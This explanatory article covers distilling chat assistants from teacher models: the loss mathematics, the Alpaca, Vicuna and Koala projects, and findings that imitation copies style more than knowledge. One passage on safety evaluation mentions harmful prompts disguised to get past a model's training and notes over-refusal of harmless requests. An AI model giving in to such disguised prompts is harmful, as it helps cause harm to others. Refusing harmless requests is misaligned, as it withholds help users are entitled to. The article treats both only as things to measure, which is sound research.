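# Distilling aligned behavior from large teacher models into smaller students

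## Training a small assistant on a larger model's answers

In knowledge distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the output of a larger one (the teacher). Developers of chat assistants use it to pass on a large model's behavior, such as answering the question a user asked and refusing harmful requests. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) cites Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an assistant with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that learned from the responses of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

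A student usually starts as a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats. After a question, a list of further questions can be as likely as an answer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that the base models GPT-2 and LLaMA often failed to follow instructions but stayed on task after training on ChatGPT's output.

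The usual remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model further on them to make similar responses more probable. People wrote the early collections by hand, but in distillation the teacher model generates the responses.

Kim and Rush (2016) developed this form of distillation for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a large translation model, had it translate every source sentence in the training set, and trained a small model on those translations instead of the human ones. They called this sequence-level distillation because the student learns from whole output sequences. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, notes that the developer then needs only source sentences, since the teacher supplies the translations. For an assistant, prompts replace the source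 sentences and answers replace the translations. Ordinary fine-tuning on such pairs is called distilled supervised fine-tuning, or dSFT.

### Responses, explanations and judgments

Stanford's Alpaca helped popularize training on teacher-written data in 2023. The teacher can write prompts as well as responses. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the teacher answers a seed prompt and then writes a refined prompt based on its answer.

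The developer can also ask the teacher to write out the reasoning steps that lead to its answer, then train the student on both the steps and the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls this the most popular approach when the developer can see only the teacher's text.

A teacher can supply judgments without writing the answers itself. The developer sends the same prompt to several models, the teacher scores their responses, and the student learns to favor a high-scoring response over a lower-scoring one. Researchers call these scores AI feedback. Training on them uses a different objective from the one below, which applies to responses and explanations.

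In token-level distillation, by contrast, the student learns from the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Commercial services mostly hide these probabilities, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that this leaves only the teacher's text to learn from.

### Why developers distill

A small model is cheaper and faster to run. Kim and Rush's best student translated ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality, and could run on an ordinary smartphone. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds that large commercial models come with usage fees and restricted access, and that users often have to send sensitive data to someone else's servers. An organization that owns a small model can keep that data on its own machines.

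Distillation also spares the developer from hiring people to write or rank answers, which is slow work. Tunstall and colleagues trained their assistant, Zephyr-7B, without any human annotation, and their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors. That time covers only the fine-tuning, because other researchers had already generated the data with OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained those models with human feedback, so Zephyr still depended indirectly on human labor.

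How much a developer saves depends on the alternative. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training used for the largest Qwen3 models. That figure is for students trained to match the teacher's token-level outputs, so it does not directly apply to training on text alone. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for school mathematics, is less favorable to distillation because developers must pay for teacher outputs, whether they use a commercial service or host an open model, and stronger teachers cost more. Its developers skipped distillation and used only reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), for about $26,000. A program can often check answers in mathematics, but it cannot check most of what a general assistant is asked, so a teacher's answers are harder to replace there.

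### What the training minimizes

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to make the responses in the dataset more probable. For a dataset of N pairs, each with a prompt x and a response y, Xu, Jiang and colleagues write the loss as

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to the whole response, and the sum runs over all the pairs. The student builds a response token by token, so log p(y | x) is itself a sum, with one term for each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the student already gave every response in the dataset a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The less probable a response is under the student, the more it adds.

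This loss has a second reading when the responses come from a teacher. Let q(y | x) be the teacher's probability of giving response y. If the developer samples responses from the teacher, then for each prompt the loss tends, as the samples grow in number, toward the cross-entropy between teacher and student:

−Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x)

Here the sum runs over all possible responses. Adding and subtracting Σ q log q splits it into two parts:

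−Σ q log p = −Σ q log q + Σ q log (q/p)

The first term on the right is the teacher's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, KL(q ‖ p), which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and equals zero only when the two match. Training changes only p, so the entropy stays constant and any drop in the loss comes from a drop in the divergence. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the fine-tuning loss in the same way, starting from the token-level divergence and dropping the term that depends only on the teacher.

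A small example shows the sizes involved. Suppose that a teacher has two possible responses to a certain prompt: it refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. The student starts at 0.5 for each. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy at the start is

−(0.9 × ln 0.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.5) = 0.693

When the student has come to match the teacher, it is

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.325

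The remaining 0.325 is the teacher's entropy, and no student can get below it. The difference, 0.368, is the KL divergence at the start of training, as a direct calculation confirms:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368

The order of the two models in KL(q ‖ p) matters. With the teacher first, this is the forward divergence, which weights each response by the teacher's probability. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) explains that it penalizes a student for giving low probability to anything that has high probability under the teacher. In the example, a student that refused 99.9% of the time would have a cross-entropy of 0.692, almost as bad as the coin-flipping student at the start. Nearly all of that comes from the one case in ten where the teacher complies. Because the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, training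 pushes a student that is more cautious than its teacher to become less cautious.

The match also depends on how the developer draws the responses. Many datasets hold one response per prompt. If the developer samples it, about one in ten prompts like this one will have a compliant answer, and the student can approach the 0.9 only by averaging over many similar prompts. If the developer always takes the most probable response, the dataset will contain only refusals for these prompts, and the student with the lowest loss will refuse every time. Kim and Rush searched for the teacher's most probable translation, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues by default took the most probable token at each step. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the single top translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, but the students still learned well from it.

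### What the loss leaves out

The loss sums only over the prompts in the dataset. If the dataset contains no requests for help with a crime, the loss has no term for how the teacher would answer one, and two students with the same loss can respond to such a request quite differently. Their responses depend on their base models and on generalization, the spread of learned behavior to similar prompts. Generalization can fall short. For example, Gudibande and colleagues saw little or no gain on tasks that their ChatGPT data hardly covered.

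During training, the student predicts the next token of text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. After an early mistake, it may be continuing a passage unlike any in the training data, so errors compound. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the responses and the teacher grade each token. This requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, and usually to its weights (the model's parameters).

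The loss from training on teacher-written text may be smaller than the argument implies. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained one-billion-parameter students from eight-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, varying only whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. The best average accuracy was 73% with teacher-written text and 72% with student-written text, though student-written text helped on harder versions of the arithmetic task. The students were trained on full token probabilities, and the tasks had checkable answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about chat assistants trained on text alone.

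### How researchers measure the result

Open-ended answers are hard to score by rule, so much of the evidence on assistants' helpfulness comes from AI judges, which are language models that score or compare other models' responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the model's score is the average. Some papers, including *Zephyr*, count each turn separately and report 160 questions. GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons when ties were excluded, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. However, AI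 judges have known biases, including a tendency to favor long answers.

In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a fixed baseline model each answer the same 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so 50% means parity with the baseline. Win rates depend on the baseline, which has changed over the years. Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-4 at 95% against the older text-davinci-003, while *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists it at 23.6% against the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues also introduced a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference from the two models, the difficulty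 of the instruction and the difference in length, and then set the length term to zero.

Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks have fixed answers, so scoring them requires no judge. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%. ARC covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. Natural Questions tests knowledge of facts found in Wikipedia. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs, which are run against tests. Developers use these benchmarks partly to check that fine-tuning has not damaged the base model's abilities.

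Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers can raise a student's chat scores much more than its knowledge scores. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, a version of it fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT. The score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, rose from 2.61 to 6.39, while accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, rose from 47.0% to 52.1%.

None of these measures covers refusal of harmful requests. To measure that, researchers send a model harmful prompts, sometimes disguised to get past its training, and report the attack success rate, the share of prompts that draw an unsafe response. The rate depends heavily on who or what judges the responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated evaluators to identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success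 rate was 1.9% according to one classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) and 7.7% according to another. A human annotator, the paper's first author, put it at 5.0%. Most of the second classifier's false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same evaluator, and even then a low rate can come from a model that refuses nearly everything. To rule that out, a study also has to count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests.

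## Alpaca, Vicuna and the first imitation chatbots

In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of base models that academic researchers could obtain and fine-tune. Within weeks, several groups had trained LLaMA models on the output of OpenAI's models and compared the results with ChatGPT. These students are called imitation models because they learn to reproduce the general behavior of a commercial chatbot from its outputs. LLaMA was a good starting point. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, could already follow basic instructions without fine-tuning, and that brief fine-tuning raised its accuracy on MMLU from 63.4% to 68.9%.

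### How Stanford built Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) presented an assistant with 7 billion parameters, trained at Stanford on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. It adapted the method of *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which had GPT-3 write tasks and answers and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. On 119 kinds of language task absent from the training data, GPT-3's score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An OpenAI model trained on human-written examples scored 40.8. Since GPT-3 was both teacher and student, the gain cannot have come from a more knowledgeable teacher. *Alpaca* instead used a separate teacher that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

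The process began with 175 tasks that Wang and colleagues had written by hand. Each had an instruction, an output and sometimes an input, such as a passage to summarize. A script picked three tasks at random and put them in a prompt as a numbered list. text-davinci-003 then continued the list to number 20, writing new instructions, inputs and outputs together. According to tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca*, the project's code repository, generating many examples per request made the data much cheaper.

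The tatsu-lab script then filtered out instructions of three words or fewer, instructions of more than 150 words, and any that mentioned things a text model cannot handle, such as images or music. It also dropped those that began with "Write a program", a phrase the teacher tended to add to ordinary tasks, which left it unclear whether the answer should be code or the result.

The last filter removed near-duplicates by discarding any new instruction whose similarity to an earlier one was above 0.7. The script calculated similarity as 2k/(m + n), where m and n are the numbers of words in the two instructions and k is the number of words in the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" have seven words each and share six, so their similarity is 12/14, or 0.86, and the script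 would keep only the first.

None of these filters checked whether an answer was correct. In *Self-Instruct*, one author inspected 200 of GPT-3's examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. The newer teacher probably made fewer errors, but other developers still removed some of its examples. *CoachLM* (2023) lists two later versions of the dataset: Alpaca-cleaned, which removed noisy examples, and AlpaGasus, which kept only a subset.

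The 52,000 examples cost less than $500 in OpenAI fees. The researchers put each example into a fixed template and trained LLaMA-7B on the whole set three times in batches of 128, for a total of about 1,200 updates. Their first run took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100.

Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, on instructions for tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. If the comparisons were independent, a 95% confidence interval for Alpaca's win rate is about 43% to 58%, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity, and observed that Alpaca seemed prone to making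 things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. In one example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma.

### Vicuna and shared ChatGPT conversations

A model had written nearly all of Alpaca's prompts. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), published 17 days later, introduced a chatbot trained on prompts from real users. LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities including UC Berkeley, collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. The group removed some inappropriate or low-quality samples and split long conversations into segments of at most 2,048 tokens, four times Alpaca's limit.

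Training the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna took a day on eight A100 processors and cost about $300, or around $1,000 without discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. LMSYS paid nothing for the teacher's answers, because ChatGPT's users had already obtained them. It released the model's weights and the training code, but not the conversations.

Alpaca's examples have one turn each, with an average response of 65 tokens. In a larger ShareGPT collection that Zheng and colleagues used for later versions of Vicuna, conversations average 2.9 turns and responses average 373 tokens. Single-turn examples lack follow-up messages, such as a request for a shorter version, a correction or a reference to "the second one", where the right reply depends on what came before. Shared conversations also show what people chose to ask a chatbot, whereas Alpaca's instructions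 were generated from 175 tasks that researchers invented.

It is less clear that the extra turns made Vicuna a better assistant. Zheng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on full conversations and another on only the first turn of each. The first scored 6.00 and the second 6.04 on MT-Bench, where half the answers are replies to follow-up questions. These scores average both turns, so they could hide a gain on the follow-ups. Training on full conversations raised the MMLU score from 44.1% to 47.1%, but the full conversations also contained twice as much text.

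Alpaca-7B scored 4.54 on MT-Bench, while Vicuna trained on 3,000 selected conversations, with about as many tokens in total as Alpaca's data, scored 5.95. Most of Vicuna's advantage on this benchmark must therefore come from something other than extra turns or data volume. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the selected conversations, and they were about five times as long as Alpaca's, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a stronger teacher from that of longer answers.

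### Why the loss covers only the assistant's words

A conversation contains text by both the user and the assistant, and LMSYS computed the loss only on the assistant's part. For a single conversation, this can be written as

L = −Σ mₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if the assistant wrote that token and 0 if the user did. The user's words still affect the result, because the student reads them before predicting each reply. But the student is not trained to predict the user's words themselves.

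The loss leaves out the user's tokens because the student will have to write answers, while a person supplies the questions. A loss over every token would also train the student to write like a user, typing errors included, and part of each update would go toward predicting the user's next question. The remaining formula is the ordinary fine-tuning loss applied to each reply, with the whole conversation up to that point as the prompt.

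Suppose a user writes 20 tokens, the assistant answers with 300, the user follows up with 10 and the assistant replies with 200. The loss then has 500 terms, and the last 200 train the student to take the first exchange into account when it answers. One pass through the conversation trains the student on both replies.

### How LMSYS arrived at 90% of ChatGPT's quality

LMSYS announced that Vicuna-13B had more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. To get this figure, the group had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, coding and mathematics. GPT-4 then compared two models' answers to each question side by side and gave each answer a score out of 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's total was 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, and 655.5 to Bard's 664, or 99%.

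A ratio of scores is hard to interpret as a share of quality. By the same calculation, LLaMA-13B, the base model without any chat training, reached 74% of Vicuna's score (513 points against 694). Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent, ranging from 638 points next to ChatGPT to 704 next to Alpaca. In the same test, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions.

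LMSYS labeled the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. GPT-4's preference for long answers may also have affected the scores. On MT-Bench's human-written questions, a later Vicuna-13B with more training data scored 6.39, or 80% of GPT-3.5's 7.94. In Zheng and colleagues' comparisons among several models, the gap was small on humanities questions, where Vicuna won 47.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 won 53.8%, but large in mathematics, where Vicuna won 18.0% and GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

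### Koala, GPT4All and GPT-4 as a teacher

Other groups tried different prompts and teachers in March and April 2023. *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) combined ShareGPT conversations with public datasets. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) sent about a million public prompts to GPT-3.5-Turbo and kept fewer than half of the results. *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023) kept Alpaca's instructions and used GPT-4 to answer them.

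| Project | Prompts | Teacher | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 instructions that a model generated from 175 seed tasks | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA-7B |
| Vicuna | About 70,000 user conversations | ChatGPT | LLaMA-7B and 13B |
| Koala | About 30,000 user conversations, plus public datasets | Mainly ChatGPT; one version adds human-rated answers | LLaMA-13B |
| GPT4All | 437,605 public prompts, including Stack Overflow coding questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo | LLaMA-7B |
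| *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* | Alpaca's 52,000 instructions | GPT-4 | LLaMA-7B |

Peng and colleagues' experiment best isolates the teacher's effect because they also followed Alpaca's training schedule. Crowd workers compared the two students on 252 instructions. On helpfulness, they preferred GPT-4's student in 54% of cases and Alpaca in 20%. On honesty and harmlessness, most votes were ties, and Alpaca was slightly ahead. The better teacher therefore made the student more helpful but not measurably safer or more truthful. *Towards Better Instruction Following Language Models for Chinese* (2023), which used ChatGPT as the judge, also found that GPT-4's answers produced a better student than GPT-3.5's.

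The choice of judge affected how close the student seemed to its teacher. Crowd workers rated GPT-4's student about as highly as GPT-4 on all three criteria. When Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to Vicuna's 80 questions, the student scored lower than its teacher.

Geng and colleagues had about 100 crowd workers compare Koala with Alpaca on two sets of 180 prompts. On the set that Alpaca's developers had used, the models did about equally well. On real user queries, the workers judged Koala better in nearly half the cases and at least as good in 70%. Geng and colleagues noted that these queries resembled Koala's training data, but they also thought the queries were closer to what an assistant would face in use. In a separate comparison, a version of Koala trained only on the ChatGPT data did slightly better than one also trained on twice as much other public data, including answers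 that people had rated. The difference may not be significant, but the extra data had no visible benefit.

Anand and colleagues discarded one prompt source for GPT4All because the teacher gave short, repetitive answers to its prompts. They spent $500 on OpenAI's service and $800 on processors, including failed runs. Their evaluation was the least thorough of the five because they measured only perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to a set of reference answers. GPT4All had lower perplexity than a version of Alpaca, but this does not show whether GPT4All writes good answers.

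### What the projects established and what they left untested

By the end of April 2023, a group with a few hundred dollars and a suitable base model could produce a chatbot that users might find comparable to a commercial one in casual use. The method also spread to other languages. One of the two datasets behind *Chinese-Vicuna* (2025) extends Alpaca's seed tasks to 534,530 multilingual samples, which cost about $6,000 to generate.

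None of the five projects tested its model on a standard knowledge benchmark such as MMLU. Zheng and colleagues later measured Alpaca-13B at 48.1% on MMLU, compared with 47.0% for its base model and 70.0% for GPT-3.5. Some of the developers had suspected such a gap. LMSYS warned that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics and might get facts wrong. Geng and colleagues suggested that small models may pick up a large model's confident style before its factual accuracy, and Gudibande and colleagues soon found evidence for this. *Orca* (2023), the report on a later student model, criticized Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala for a narrow range of tasks, simple prompts and evaluations that overstated the benefits.

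The projects also did not measure how often their models refused harmful requests. Peng and colleagues evaluated harmlessness, but on ordinary user instructions, which rarely call for a refusal. The Stanford group said it had not trained Alpaca to be safe, and LMSYS said it had not done enough to guarantee Vicuna's safety. Geng and colleagues included some adversarial prompts in Koala's training data.

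All three groups relied on OpenAI's moderation tool to catch harmful content in their public demos. Stanford later took its demo offline, partly because its filters were inadequate. Such filters are separate from the model, so anyone who downloaded Vicuna's weights could run the model without them.

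## Why imitation models copied style more than capability

The early imitation projects did not show whether their students had gained knowledge or only learned to present answers better. Gudibande and colleagues, including several of Koala's developers, tested this later in 2023. They trained students on ChatGPT's output, varied the base model and the amount of data, and compared people's ratings with benchmark scores.

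### Broad and targeted imitation

The students started from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion or 13 billion). For broad imitation, the researchers combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They trained students on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this mixture, in a single pass.

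*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* tested targeted imitation on a single benchmark, Natural Questions. The researchers started with ten questions like those in the benchmark, such as what the bird in *The Lion King* is called, each with an answer of a few words. They then repeatedly showed ChatGPT five examples and asked for similar but distinct ones, until they had 6,000 more.

The group had 71 crowd workers, who did not know which model had written each answer, compare the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The prompts included no coding tasks because crowd workers could not review code reliably.

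The benchmarks gave a different picture. Broad imitation did not improve on the base model in general knowledge (MMLU), factual recall (Natural Questions) or programming (HumanEval), and more imitation data did not help. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT scored 31 and the LLaMA students scored as follows:

| Model size | Base model | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
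| 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The share of the gap to ChatGPT that a student closed is

(student − base) / (ChatGPT − base)

For the 13-billion-parameter model, targeted imitation closed 64% of the gap between the base model's score and ChatGPT's, or (27 − 20) / (31 − 20). Broad imitation lowered the score from 20 to 15, which widened the gap by 45%. For the smaller model, targeted imitation closed 36% of the gap and broad imitation widened it by 50%.

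These scores depend on answer format as well as knowledge. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference text, so a student that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points on facts it still has. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Much of the gain from targeted imitation probably also came from practice in giving short factual answers, since six thousand examples can cover only a small part of what the benchmark could test. Broad imitation can also raise knowledge scores, as it did for Vicuna-13B, which gained five points on MMLU.

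The evidence on style is clearer. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the LLaMA base model did so 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data and 81% after 150 million. A second ChatGPT answer used a list 83% of the time, so the student had little room left to improve. The correlation between the lengths of the student's and ChatGPT's answers rose from −0.11 to 0.62, compared with 0.67 between two ChatGPT answers. GPT-4 classified 57% of the base model's outputs as authoritative in tone, and 99% after 20 million tokens of imitation data.

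An answer can have all of these features and still be wrong. When asked how one type of reinforcement learning algorithm improves on an older one, the best student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much like ChatGPT, but its answer was completely inaccurate while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. A crowd worker without expertise could easily miss the errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Some of what the students copied was still useful, since their outputs became less toxic, like ChatGPT's.

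### Pretraining as the source of knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its capabilities from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that fine-tuning mainly brings them out. On this view, it was unreasonable to expect an imitation dataset about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data to add much new knowledge. Using a larger base model steadily improved benchmark scores, and they recommended that developers improve base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

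Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proposed a similar idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, taking three-quarters from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and writing most of the rest themselves. No teacher model supplied the answers, so the experiment tests fine-tuning separately from any effect of a more capable teacher.

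On 300 prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data, ChatGPT's ratings of the models' helpfulness stayed level. More varied prompts and better answers did raise the ratings.

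All of these results are preference ratings, which Gudibande and colleagues found to be a poor guide to capability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with an objective test. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On new GSM8K problems, the first got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model's answer 0.24% of the time.

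Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Formatting mistakes leveled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by the same factor, 2^(1/b), with no plateau in the range tested.

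Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what counts as superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines it narrowly, as whatever a base model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. Such changes made a model safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the fully aligned model on mathematics and TruthfulQA.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced this with a measure of information. They define the complexity of a task T, at performance level δ and given a model's weights θ, as

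C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. No one can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. The base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program that short cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must have come from pretraining.

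The final gains took far more information. The same model reached 78.4% with a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs barely improved on that. The smaller SmolLM3 needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore accept Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on more than a few examples can bring further gains, but disagree that it counts against the hypothesis. Whichever side is right, a short program has room for only a few new facts, so most of the knowledge a task requires must already be in the model.

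### How copying could teach a student to guess

Gudibande and colleagues also suggested that training on a better model's answers may harm a student model. Citing John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg, they argued that training a student to output facts it has not already learned teaches it to guess.

The fine-tuning loss shows why this could happen. Suppose that a question asks where a minor composer was born, and that the student can narrow the answer down to four equally likely towns. The teacher knows the town and always names it. If the student gives each town a probability of 0.25, the loss on the answer is

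−ln 0.25 = 1.386

If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.5 and each town 0.125, the loss is

−ln 0.125 = 2.079

The teacher never writes "I don't know" here, so any probability the student gives to that reply adds to the loss. Over many such questions, the student with the lowest loss always names a town and is wrong three times out of four. The same training example doesn't teach a student that already knows the birthplace to guess. The problem therefore comes from the difference in knowledge between teacher and student, and can arise even if every answer in the dataset is true.

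In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test on Google's PaLM 2-S, using short factual questions. For each question, they prompted the base model in 10 different ways and collected 170 answers. If none was correct, they labeled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

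The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at peak accuracy on separate questions, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown examples had done almost no harm because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. A model trained only on unknown facts then scored 25.8% on the test questions, down from 37.5% at the earlier stopping point. Its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% even on facts the base model had reliably got right. The overall score of a model trained on facts the base model sometimes got right fell only from 43.6% to 43.2%.

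Gekhman and colleagues summarized the effect in a regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the dataset made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the dataset is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half has a predicted accuracy of 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown half, the prediction drops to 36.4%, slightly below the starting value.

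A later experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) produced the same pattern. Accuracy on known facts left out of the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed level.

These two studies show that learning new facts can damage a model's recall of old ones, which is not quite the same as learning to guess. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) addresses guessing more directly. When a fine-tuned model was asked a question outside its knowledge, its wrong answers tended to resemble the responses it had seen for unfamiliar training examples. If developers change those responses to "I don't know", the model learns to say that instead. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru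 and colleagues, 2024) similarly traced some errors to words that models had copied from related training examples.

The guessing argument is well supported as a general mechanism, but it may not explain the fall from 20 to 15 on Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues trained their students for only one pass over the data, whereas the harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments appeared after many passes. The shift to conversational answers seems the more likely cause, though the models and data differ too much for a firm conclusion.

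### Larger datasets and stronger base models

Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their study. They used simple methods to collect data and trained only with supervised fine-tuning, although a teacher can also supply feedback for other kinds of training. ChatGPT might have seen some benchmark questions in pretraining, which would exaggerate its lead over the imitation models. The study's dataset of 150 million tokens was small by later standards. The developers of the Orca models responded by training on answers that spelled out the teacher's reasoning.

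Work from 2025 shows large gains in reasoning from bigger datasets of this kind. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and several smaller students trained on its output. The student based on Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. This student did much better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The students were reportedly trained on 800,000 responses (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, 2025).

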